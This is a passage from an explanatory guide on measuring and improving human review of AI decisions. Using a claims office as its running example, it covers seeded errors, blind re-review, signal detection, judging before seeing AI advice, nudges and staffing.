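Suppose the claims office's clerks review all 10,000 daily claims, with a catch rate of 80% and a false override rate of 2%. They will correct 400 of the 500 errors and spoil 190 right answers. That makes 590 overrides, or 5.9% of all claims.

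Now suppose the clerks make only 50 overrides a day, or 0.5%. Even if every override corrected an error, they would catch only 50 of the 500 errors. In general, the catch rate can't be higher than the override rate divided by the error rate, which here is 0.5/5, or 10%.

The error rate should come from a random audit sample, so it will be slightly uncertain. If auditors found 100 errors in 2,000 claims, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 4.1%. The upper limit on the catch rate would then rise from 10% to 12%, which is still very low.

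The expected override rate also depends on which claims the clerks see. In the queue of 1,000 low-confidence claims, where 30% of the model's answers are wrong, the same clerks should make about 254 overrides, or 25%. An override rate of 5.9% in this queue would be a bad sign, because it would mean the clerks caught at most 20% of the wrong answers.

An overall override rate can hide a review that rarely corrects one kind of error. Suppose the model pays 8,000 claims and refuses 2,000, with 250 errors in each group, and the clerks override 440 payments and 10 refusals. The overall override rate of 4.5% is close to the 5% error rate, but the clerks have corrected at most 10 of the 250 wrongful refusals, or 4%. An auditor should calculate this maximum separately for each kind of answer, especially where the organisation gains from one of them.

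The same records can identify individual clerks who need a closer look. If the expected override rate is 5.9%, a clerk who reviews 100 random claims has only a 0.2% chance of overriding none of them.

A very low override rate can show that a review is failing, but a normal rate can't show that it works, because reviewers who override at random can produce one too. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective piece without new data, lists the detection of seeded errors, review times and override rates as signs of whether a review is real.

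### Building seeded errors

Seeded errors measure the catch rate directly. The claims office could make them as follows.

1. Collect real errors that audits, appeals and complaints have revealed. Choose them so that each kind of mistake is as common among the seeds as it is among the errors in a random audit.
2. Take the claims from closed files, so that no claimant is waiting for an answer. Change names, dates and policy numbers, but keep the model's original wrong answer, confidence and explanation.
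3. Add closed claims that the model got right. Without them, a clerk who overrode every old-looking claim would get a perfect score.
4. Spread both sets across clerks, days and hours. Someone outside the review team should keep the list.
5. Block these claims from the payment and letter systems before they enter the queue. At the end of each day, check that every one that went in has come out, and delete the clerks' answers from the training data and the ordinary statistics.

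Test errors are too easy to catch if a manager saves time by taking random claims that the model got right and reversing its answers. The model seldom makes such errors, and its explanation will no longer fit the reversed answer.

The mix of errors in a test matters as much as the realism of each case. If clerks catch 90% of obvious errors and 40% of subtle ones, and 80% of the model's real errors are subtle, their true catch rate is 50%. A test with equal numbers of obvious and subtle errors would give a rate of 65%. Drawing test cases only from appeals would also distort the mix, because people who receive a payment by mistake rarely appeal.

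Stored answers may not be enough to test human review of a system that takes actions as it works. Chatrath and colleagues note that saved runs are enough if people only accept or escalate a finished result. If a person's intervention changes what the system does next, the test has to run live or in a simulation. Anthropic's experiment avoided any damage by changing only the text of the permission prompt.

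### How many seeded errors are enough

If the clerks catch 35 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 81%. The table shows how the interval narrows as the number of seeded errors grows.

| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 56–81% |
| 100 | 70 | 60–78% |
| 200 | 140 | 63–76% |
| 400 | 280 | 65–74% |

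Fifty seeds are enough to distinguish a working review from a rubber stamp, and at five a day they would take only two working weeks. They aren't enough to show that the catch rate is above 60%, or to learn much about individual clerks, since each of 20 clerks would get only two or three. The intervals also assume that each catch is independent of the others. If a few clerks catch everything and the rest catch nothing, the true uncertainty is greater than the intervals show.

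Seeding can change the behaviour it measures. The visual search experiments showed that people miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so the test may overstate how many errors a reviewer will catch once it ends. If a reviewer sees 1,000 claims a day and only one is wrong, five seeds raise the number of errors from one to six, whereas five more hardly matter in a queue that already contains 300. The office can avoid this problem by seeding permanently, because the test conditions are then the normal ones.

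### False weapons in airport X-rays

Airport security uses a form of permanent seeding called threat image projection. Software inserts a realistic but fictional threat, such as a gun, into the X-ray image of a bag at moments the screener can't predict, and the screener has to respond as if it were real. According to the EDPS, the software then gives the screener immediate feedback on both detections and misses.

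The seed is easy to remove because the gun exists only on the screen. The real bag still needs an ordinary check afterwards, since it could contain a real threat.

The EDPS recommends the technique to organisations that oversee automated decisions, mainly to keep people alert, but it gives no detection rates. Airport screening is therefore a useful precedent for how to run such a test, but not evidence of how well it works on reviewers of AI. A claims office would also find the test harder to copy than it might expect, because a gun is a threat in any bag, while a refusal is wrong only because of how the policy, the dates and the damage fit together. Searching an image also doesn't test whether a screener can resist a machine's stated answer, which is the ability most in doubt for the clerk.

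Immediate feedback can make the measured catch rate less reliable. It shows reviewers which cases were tests, and they may learn to recognise later ones by some accidental feature, such as an old form. An office that mainly wants to measure the catch rate could hold back the results until the test is over.

### Blind re-review

An auditor can also measure how often reviewers catch the model's real errors. In a blind re-review, a second person uses the original files to decide a random sample of reviewed cases, without seeing the model's answers or the first reviewer's decisions. The auditor then compares the second person's decisions with both.

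Suppose the auditor draws 500 claims from the low-confidence queue. The second judges should find the model wrong on about 150 of them. If the clerks corrected 120 of those, their catch rate is 80%, with an interval from 73% to 86%. If they also changed 7 of the 350 right answers, their false override rate is 2%.

At ten minutes a claim, this takes about 83 hours. If the clerks instead reviewed every claim, and 5% of the model's answers were wrong, the auditor would need to check 3,000 claims, which would take 500 hours, to find the same number of errors (150). Seeding errors therefore saves a lot of time when real errors are rare. When they are common, blind re-review is better because nobody has to guess what a realistic error looks like.

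The second judges also make mistakes, which can make a good review look poor. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 random claims wrong and the clerks reviewing them never err. If the second judges are wrong on 3% of claims, they will confirm about 48 of the clerks' 50 corrections, but they will also mark about 28 of the model's 950 right answers as errors the clerks missed. The clerks will then appear to have caught only about 48 of 76 errors, or 63%.

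Two judges can solve most of this problem if they decide each claim separately and a third settles their disagreements. The EDPS describes a similar arrangement for live decisions, where two people assess a case in parallel without knowing each other's answer. Showing the second judge the first decision would be quicker, but it would encourage the same deference that the audit is meant to detect.

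The EDPS also warns that sampling finds harm only after it has happened and can miss errors that fall mainly on one group. If 2% of claimants wrote in a foreign language, a random sample of 500 claims would include about ten of theirs. An auditor who suspects errors in those claims should sample them separately.

### Skill and willingness to override

A clerk's catch rate may be low because the clerk can't tell right answers from wrong ones, or because the clerk notices the wrong ones but hesitates to override them. The two causes call for different remedies. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates them.

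The theory treats each case as producing some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong answers produce more suspicion on average than right ones, but the two overlap. The reviewer overrides when suspicion passes a personal threshold. Two formulas describe the reviewer:

sensitivity (d′) = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

reluctance = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(2%) is −2.05. Sensitivity is zero for someone who overrides at random, and it rises with the ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. Psychologists call the second quantity the criterion, and a higher value means the reviewer needs more suspicion before overriding.

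The table compares four clerks. The last two columns show the number of errors each would correct minus the number of right answers each would spoil, first if they reviewed all 10,000 claims and then if they reviewed only the 1,000 in the low-confidence queue.

| Clerk | Catch rate | False override rate | Sensitivity | Reluctance | Net gain, all claims | Net gain, queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
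| A | 80% | 2% | 2.9 | 0.6 | 210 | 226 |
| B | 60% | 0.4% | 2.9 | 1.2 | 262 | 177 |
| C | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 | −650 | 110 |
| D | 16% | 0.4% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 42 | 45 |

B and C have the same catch rate but different problems. B is as good as A at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones but overrides less readily, perhaps because the office penalises mistaken overrides. Training in spotting errors would help C more than B.

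B's reluctance to override is sometimes an advantage. When only 5% of answers are wrong, B corrects fewer errors than A but leaves fewer wrong answers overall, because A changes so many right answers to wrong ones. In the queue, where 30% of answers are wrong, A does better. An auditor who treated every increase in overrides as an improvement would therefore sometimes make the office's decisions worse.

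The formulas can't distinguish skipping from poor judgement or caution. D is as able as A and as willing to reject a claim, but reads only one claim in five and approves the rest. The formulas therefore give D both a lower sensitivity and a greater reluctance to reject. They also assume that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, which may not be true. The auditor should check the log to see which files D opened before sending D for training.

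The calculation needs an adjustment for clerks who catch everything or nothing, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. A common solution is to add half a case to each count and one case to each total. A clerk who approved all 50 wrong answers and all 50 right ones would then get a rate of 0.5/51 on both, and a sensitivity of zero.

### Time per case

Time is the easiest of the four conditions to check, but it is the weakest evidence that the clerk thought about the case. If a file takes at least two minutes to open and read, an approval after two seconds can't have been a real review. An approval after twenty minutes proves little, because the clerk may have been away or may have spent the time confirming the model's answer, as the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers online tended to do.

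The time a reviewer needs depends on the judgement. In an example from the EDPS, a reviewer can quickly confirm that an image shows a person driving, but needs longer to decide whether it shows an offence. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest a minimum time budget for safety-critical reviews and list the average time per case as an indicator. But an average can hide very quick approvals. If clerks approve half their claims in 10 seconds and spend 5 minutes 50 seconds on each of the others, the average is still three minutes. An auditor should look at the whole distribution of review times, and especially at how quickly clerks approved the answers that later proved wrong.

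Staffing records can be used to calculate the maximum average time reviewers could have spent on each case, without relying on click data. Eight clerks working eight hours each have 64 hours between them. If they review 1,000 claims in a day, they can't have spent more than an average of about 3 minutes 50 seconds on each.

### An order of tests for an auditor

An auditor should begin with the tests that need few resources and can show on their own whether a review is real. Chatrath and colleagues choose an oversight policy first and then test it, unchanged, on cases they haven't used before. The office should likewise set its staffing, thresholds and pass mark before the results come in.

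1. Follow past overrides to the end. The auditor takes about 100 recent overrides and checks how many took effect. If supervisors reversed most of them, the reviewers lack authority, and the office has to fix that before anything else is worth testing. Managers could let every override stand while the auditor is in the building, so the sample should come from before they knew of the audit.

2. Watch the work and count the hours. The auditor sits beside several clerks to see which documents they can open, then divides the hours on the payroll by the number of cases. Clerks can leave files open to lengthen the recorded times, and managers can bring in extra staff for the week. A year's payroll is harder to dress up.

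3. Compare the override rate with the error rate. An office that hears it should have 5.9% overrides can simply set clerks a quota, which they might meet by changing answers at random or adjusting payments by a dollar. The auditor should count only changes that matter and have blind judges check a sample of them. The office may also understate the error rate. If it claimed that only 1% of answers were wrong, an override rate of 0.5% would be compatible with a catch rate of 50% instead of 10%. The auditor should therefore draw the audit sample and choose its judges.

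4. Add seeded errors. Managers may supply easy ones, and clerks who spot a test may warn their colleagues. The auditor should select the cases and compare the clerks' ordinary override rate during the test with the rate in earlier months. A sudden rise suggests that people knew they were being watched and that the measured catch rate is too high.

5. Re-review real cases blind. This takes the most work, but it shows whether the catch rate on seeded errors also holds for real ones. Judges from the same office may guess what a colleague decided and be slow to contradict it, so outsiders are preferable. Even they may not supply their own judgement. McClune cites a report by 404 Media that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. Test claims that common chatbots get wrong can reveal this, as they can with labellers.

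## Changing the work so that reviewers check

Suppose an audit finds that the claims office's clerks catch only 30% of the model's errors. If they can't open the files, have too little time or need permission to change an answer, the office has to fix that first. If they have everything they need and still approve wrong answers, the office can change when they see the model's answer, what appears beside it, how many claims they get and how hard it is for them to disagree. Researchers have tested the first two kinds of change in randomised experiments. The case for the other two depends more on arithmetic and on how time pressure affects reviewers.

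### Judging first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think about the case. Doctors used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose before they had AI. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice. In an online experiment, they showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient for 75% of the meals.

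In two of the designs, people immediately saw the AI's answer and an explanation. In the three forcing designs, they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the AI's answer, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

| | No AI | Answer and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
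| Copied the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's mistakes that people corrected, but people did far better on those meals without the AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must also have rejected more of the AI's right answers. The averages imply that people's accuracy on the meals the AI got right was about 72% with explanations and 67% with forcing, although a gap that small could be due to chance.

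If the claims office got the same changes on all 10,000 claims, its clerks would correct 95 more errors but make 475 more right answers wrong. In the queue of 1,000 low-confidence claims, they would correct 57 more errors and make 35 more right answers wrong. Forcing therefore makes more sense for doubtful cases than for reviewing every claim. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex and tended to prefer designs with which they did worse on the AI's mistakes. People who enjoy demanding thinking gained the most from forcing.

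*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Dong Yan, 2026) reports a stronger result for answering first. Student teachers at a Chinese university read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. The AI's advice matched the view of an expert panel in six scenarios and contained a deliberate error in the other six. With misleading advice, those who answered first chose the experts' plan and reason 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. With good advice, the rates were 65.2% and 66.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, half the advice was wrong, far more than most reviewers see.

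*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes similar results from two experiments on legal judgements. People who judged before seeing wrong AI advice were more accurate than others who judged after seeing it. This compares unaided with aided judgements, so it doesn't show that people keep a good first answer once the AI contradicts it. Some attempts to make reviewers check have failed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing steps did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

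### When the AI gets steadily worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of judging first as a safeguard against a failing system. Its 48 participants were 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds, half of them abnormal, as "normal" or "abnormal" with advice they believed came from an AI. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

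The researchers had in fact set the advice by hand. It was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a sign that something had broken. Half the participants saw the advice before listening. The others listened first and gave an answer and a confidence rating. They then saw the advice and could listen again and change their answer.

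Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and judging first did not prevent the decline. In the last block, people who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group, the 95% interval for this 13-point gap runs from roughly −2 to 27 points, so the result is weak evidence that judging first does harm. It is better evidence that judging first gave no useful protection, because the interval excludes a benefit of more than about two points.

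The first answers stayed about equally accurate in every block, so people were giving up sound judgements. Their confidence in those answers fell as the AI got worse, and fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led participants to doubt themselves when the AI disagreed.

On any single sound, that doubt was reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. When they disagree, either the AI is right and the doctor wrong (0.96 × 0.20 = 0.192) or the reverse (0.04 × 0.80 = 0.032). The odds favour the AI by six to one, so the doctor should switch. Making a first judgement creates a disagreement but gives the doctor no new reason to think the AI is wrong.

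The evidence against the AI was the number of disagreements. If the AI were really 96% accurate, this doctor would disagree with it on about two sounds in ten. If it were always wrong, they would disagree on about eight, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 5,000 blocks of ten with a 96% accurate AI. But people don't keep such a count in their heads. Only 12.5% of the participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked about changes.

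If an office has its clerks judge each case before they see the model's answer, software can easily store those first answers and count how often they differ from the model's. The office could then raise an alarm whenever disagreements become more frequent than usual, even if every clerk goes on to accept the model's answer. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect a malfunction than a doctor with a patient waiting.

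Nearly half the participants reported no professional experience. Participants knew each patient's age group and sex and where on the body the recording was made, but had no vital signs or other clinical information. These conditions made the test harder, though working in a quiet room without the interruptions of a ward made it easier. An AI that is wrong every time is also unusual. The blocks always came in the same order, and the mismatched pictures may have caused part of the drop in the last block.

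The doctors may have differed from Yan's student teachers because they could check less. The teachers had to choose a reason as well as a plan, and could compare both with the advice and the facts of the scenario. The doctors got one word from a system with an impressive record. If that explanation is right, a clerk who judges first should also record the policy clause or document that decided the claim, so that any disagreement with the model can be checked against the file.

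### Nudges

A behavioural nudge changes how a choice is presented without restricting it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy score and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The light was based on ratings from three language models from different families.

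Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging after the trial in which 44 doctors reasoned worse when they saw planted errors, despite 20 hours of training. But the nudge trial can't separate the effects of the nudge's two parts, and the light is really an automated second opinion.

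The warning light's value therefore depends on whether the other models spot the errors. Suppose clerks catch 40% of a model's errors unaided. With the light, they catch 80% of the errors it flags but only 10% of those it marks green, because green reassures them. If the light flags 70% of the errors, the overall catch rate rises to 59%. If the models share most of each other's mistakes and the light flags only 30%, the rate falls to 31%. Planted errors may be easier for other models to detect than natural ones, so an office should test its lights on errors from its own audits.

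### Explanations and confidence scores

The evidence for adding an explanation to every answer is poor. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) studied tutoring decisions and found that wrong suggestions misled people whether they came as a label alone, with written reasoning or with highlighted text. When people saw only a wrong label, experienced tutors gave a wrong answer 66% of the time and online crowd workers 75.5%.

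Showing reviewers how confident the AI is has done little better than explaining its answers. One of Buçinca and colleagues' designs warned people when the AI was unsure, and it worked no better than the explanation alone. Such a warning also can't help when the AI is confident but wrong. An explanation is worth adding only if it makes checking faster, as a link to the relevant policy clause does.

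### Telling reviewers when they were wrong

Reviewers can learn when to trust a model only if they find out which answers were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that only ten had any condition with outcome feedback, in which people learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study had one session, no practice and 30 cases.

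Synergy was higher with feedback than without it (g = 0.34), but the 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.69. The difference was clearer when the AI also gave explanations. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both, they tended to do better (g = 0.3, interval −0.18 to 0.48), although only 24 of the 370 results came from this condition. Explanations may become useful once people have learned which kinds come with wrong answers.

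Berger and colleagues point out that none of the studies varied feedback at random. Researchers who provided feedback may also have chosen tasks that are easier to learn. Berger and colleagues' result is a good reason to run the experiment, but a weak basis for expecting any particular gain.

Feedback is harder to give at work, where nobody has the correct answers and many errors are never discovered. Raw outcomes can also mislead, as they did the doctors who saw whether every imaginary patient recovered and still believed that a useless drug worked. The office would have to produce the feedback itself through blind re-review. Re-reviewing 500 claims from the queue takes about 83 hours. With 20 clerks, each would get 25 verdicts on their own work, including seven or eight on claims that the model got wrong. The clerks should see their mistaken overrides as well as the errors they missed,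 or they will learn only to be more suspicious.

### Limiting the caseload

People rely more on advice when they are under time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, participants moved on average about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, and the AI's estimate influenced them more under time pressure. Capping the number of cases per reviewer protects the time for each one. At ten minutes a claim, a reviewer working eight hours without breaks can check 48 claims a day.

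A cap leaves other cases waiting or unreviewed, so it doesn't always reduce errors. Suppose 2,000 claims fall below the threshold after a hailstorm, and 600 of them are wrong. The clerks have time to spend ten minutes each on half the claims or five minutes each on all of them. If the least certain 1,000 contain 400 of the errors and the clerks catch 80% of those at ten minutes each, they will correct 320. Spending five minutes on every claim would be better only if the clerks still caught more than 53% of all the errors. The office can measure the catch rate in a trial at both speeds. The cap is much easier to defend when claims can safely wait a week.

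When volume keeps growing, hiring only postpones the problem. Naito calculates that if the total work of reviewing grows by 30% a year, a doubled staff can keep up for only 2.6 years. He proposes limiting the work that enters review instead. He would measure that work by features a computer can count, such as pages and references, because 100 complex files take much longer to review than 100 simple ones. The proposal is theoretical, and Naito accepts that it raises problems of delay and unequal access. An insurer that capped claims this way would make customers wait because it had too few staff. It would be fairer to cap the number of decisions the model issues for review each day and have clerks decide the remaining claims in the ordinary way.

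### A second reviewer

Two reviewers catch more errors than one, but by less than people tend to expect. Suppose each clerk misses a share m of the errors. Both will miss a share

m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the clerks miss exactly the same errors. The table takes two clerks who each catch 60% of the 300 errors in the low-confidence queue, and counts an error as caught if either of them spots it.

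| Correlation (ρ) | Caught by at least one clerk | Extra errors caught by the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 72 |
| 0.25 | 78% | 54 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 36 |
| 0.75 | 66% | 18 |
| 1 | 60% | 0 |

The clerks' results can be highly correlated even if they never talk to each other. If 60% of the errors are obvious and each clerk catches 90% of them, while the other 40% are subtle and each catches 15%, the overall catch rate is 60% and the correlation is 0.56. The second clerk mostly finds the same obvious errors. Showing both clerks the model's answer raises the correlation further, since the same convincing mistake can mislead both. A second clerk who sees a colleague's approval has another reason to agree.

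Reviewing all 1,000 claims a second time costs $5,000, at $5 a review. Each error costs $200, so the second review has to catch 25 more errors to pay for itself, and more than that if the second clerk changes any right answers to wrong ones. The correlation therefore has to be below about 0.65.

Using the second clerk only for disagreements takes less staff time. The first clerk decides each claim without seeing the model's answer. If the two differ, a second clerk decides the claim without knowing who gave which answer. If clerks are right 90% of the time, about 340 of the 1,000 claims would go to the second clerk. About 64 errors would remain, compared with 100 if one clerk decided every claim alone. If the second clerk repeated half of the first one's mistakes, about 80 would remain. The first clerk also can't lose confidence and withdraw a correct answer, which was the weakness in the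 heart-sound experiment.

### Fewer and larger decisions

People who reject 3% of an AI agent's single actions reject 39% of its plans. A claims office can also move review to a level where mistakes are easier to see. If a model misreads a new invoice format on 300 claims a day, a clerk who sees those claims one at a time among hundreds of others may miss the pattern. If the claims are grouped, the clerk can check a few files to see whether the model reads the format correctly. If 10% of a group is wrong, a sample of 10 has a 65% chance of including an error, and a sample of 30 has a 96% chance.

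Grouping can also lead reviewers to sign refusals fifty at a time, as Cigna's former doctors described. Guarding against this requires that the reviewer open real files, that the claims in a group raise the same question, and that one error stop the whole group. Even then, checking a sample doesn't satisfy rules that require a person to consider each decision, such as Arizona's for denials of health insurance claims. The method suits payments and changes to the model's rules better than refusals. Its effect on the share of errors that reviewers catch has not been measured.

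### Protecting people who disagree

If the office blamed clerks equally for bad overrides and bad approvals, a clerk would need to be only 50% sure of an error before overriding, rather than 90% as in the earlier example.

The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), a bill by Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, would do this by law in American health care. Employers could not dismiss or demote a health professional, or give them a worse rating or schedule, for properly overriding an AI system. The bill covers professionals who decide on coverage for insurers and those who treat patients. It sets penalties of up to $76,987 for a violation and ten times that for a repeated one. LegiScan's *Right to Override Act* (2025) lists no step after the bill's introduction in October 2025.

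The bill would also stop employers from sharing data on how often an individual professional overrides the system. This protects staff from scorecards like the one Cigna sent its doctors, but it could hide a reviewer who approves everything. An office could resolve the conflict by giving managers only group figures and giving individual figures to an auditor who has no say over pay or promotion.

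California has instead made agreeing with the system take more work, which removes one advantage of approving. Under SB 947, in force from July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. The person who decides must bring evidence that corroborates the system's decision rather than merely approve it, according to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). A reviewer may still look only for evidence that supports the system, as the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers tended to do. From January 2027, a separate law, AB 1979, requires Californian clinics and hospitals to take "reasonable steps" to preserve clinicians' independent judgement, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026).

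Reviewers need time to give reasons, and the employer has to provide it. If a clerk takes six minutes to check a claim and another three to note the deciding evidence, the clerk can finish 53 claims in an eight-hour day instead of 80.

### Redesign, move, automate or withdraw

Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight succeeds when people and AI together do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. Participants in their study failed both standards. In the first block, they were less accurate with the AI than the AI was by itself, which is a reason to remove the reviewer. The results from the other three blocks are a reason to remove the AI instead, because participants were less accurate after seeing its advice than before.

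An institution therefore needs to measure the accuracy of people alone, the system alone and the two together on the same kind of case. It can randomly assign cases to reviewers who see the system's answer and reviewers who don't, and have blind judges decide the right answers. Distinguishing 93% accuracy from 95% takes about 2,200 cases in each group. The institution should weight errors by the harm they do to everyone affected, since an insurer that counts only its own costs may give wrongful refusals too little weight.

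It can then decide in this order.

1. Check whether the system should be in use at all. If people alone do better than people with the system, and the system alone does no better either, the institution should switch it off while it looks for a remedy. The same applies if nobody can establish what a right answer would be, as with the "employment potential" that Polish job centres scored.

2. Redesign the review if reviewers could catch more and the cases justify the expense. A weak review may be worth keeping in the meantime. Clerks who catch 30% of errors and spoil 1% of right answers still correct 83 more claims than they spoil in the low-confidence queue, which saves $16,600 for $5,000 of work. The office should start with files, time and authority, then try judging first or a blind second reading on part of the queue. It should fix the result it needs and the end date beforehand, because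 a promised improvement can otherwise excuse a failing review for years.

3. Move people to audits and appeals if review still adds little or does harm, the system alone is accurate enough, and its mistakes can be put right. The people affected have to know about the decision, be able to contest it cheaply and get an answer from someone with the file and the power to change it. Random audits have to continue too, because many people with a good case never appeal. The law may not allow this for every decision.

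4. Automate one side of the decision if the errors on that side are cheap or rare. Suppose the model pays 8,000 claims and refuses 2,000, with 250 errors in each group, and the clerks have a catch rate of 80% and a false override rate of 2%. Reviewing every payment would cost $40,000 and leave 45 fewer errors, worth $9,000. Reviewing every refusal would cost $10,000 and leave 165 fewer, worth $33,000. The office should let ordinary payments through, subject to a limit on the amount and random audits, and use its clerks for the refusals. Colorado has written a similar division into law for health insurance. One of the legislators behind the law says in EIN Presswire's *Polis Signs Bill to Strengthen AI Guardrails in Healthcare* that AI may speed up approvals but may not be the only basis for a denial.

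5. Do not deploy the system if its errors are grave, nobody can undo them in time, and tests show that reviewers miss too many of them. Audits and appeals come too late for such errors. The institution may still be able to use the system for something narrower. A face-recognition match could prompt detectives to look for a fingerprint or a phone record, for example, provided that they may not arrest anyone until they have found independent evidence.
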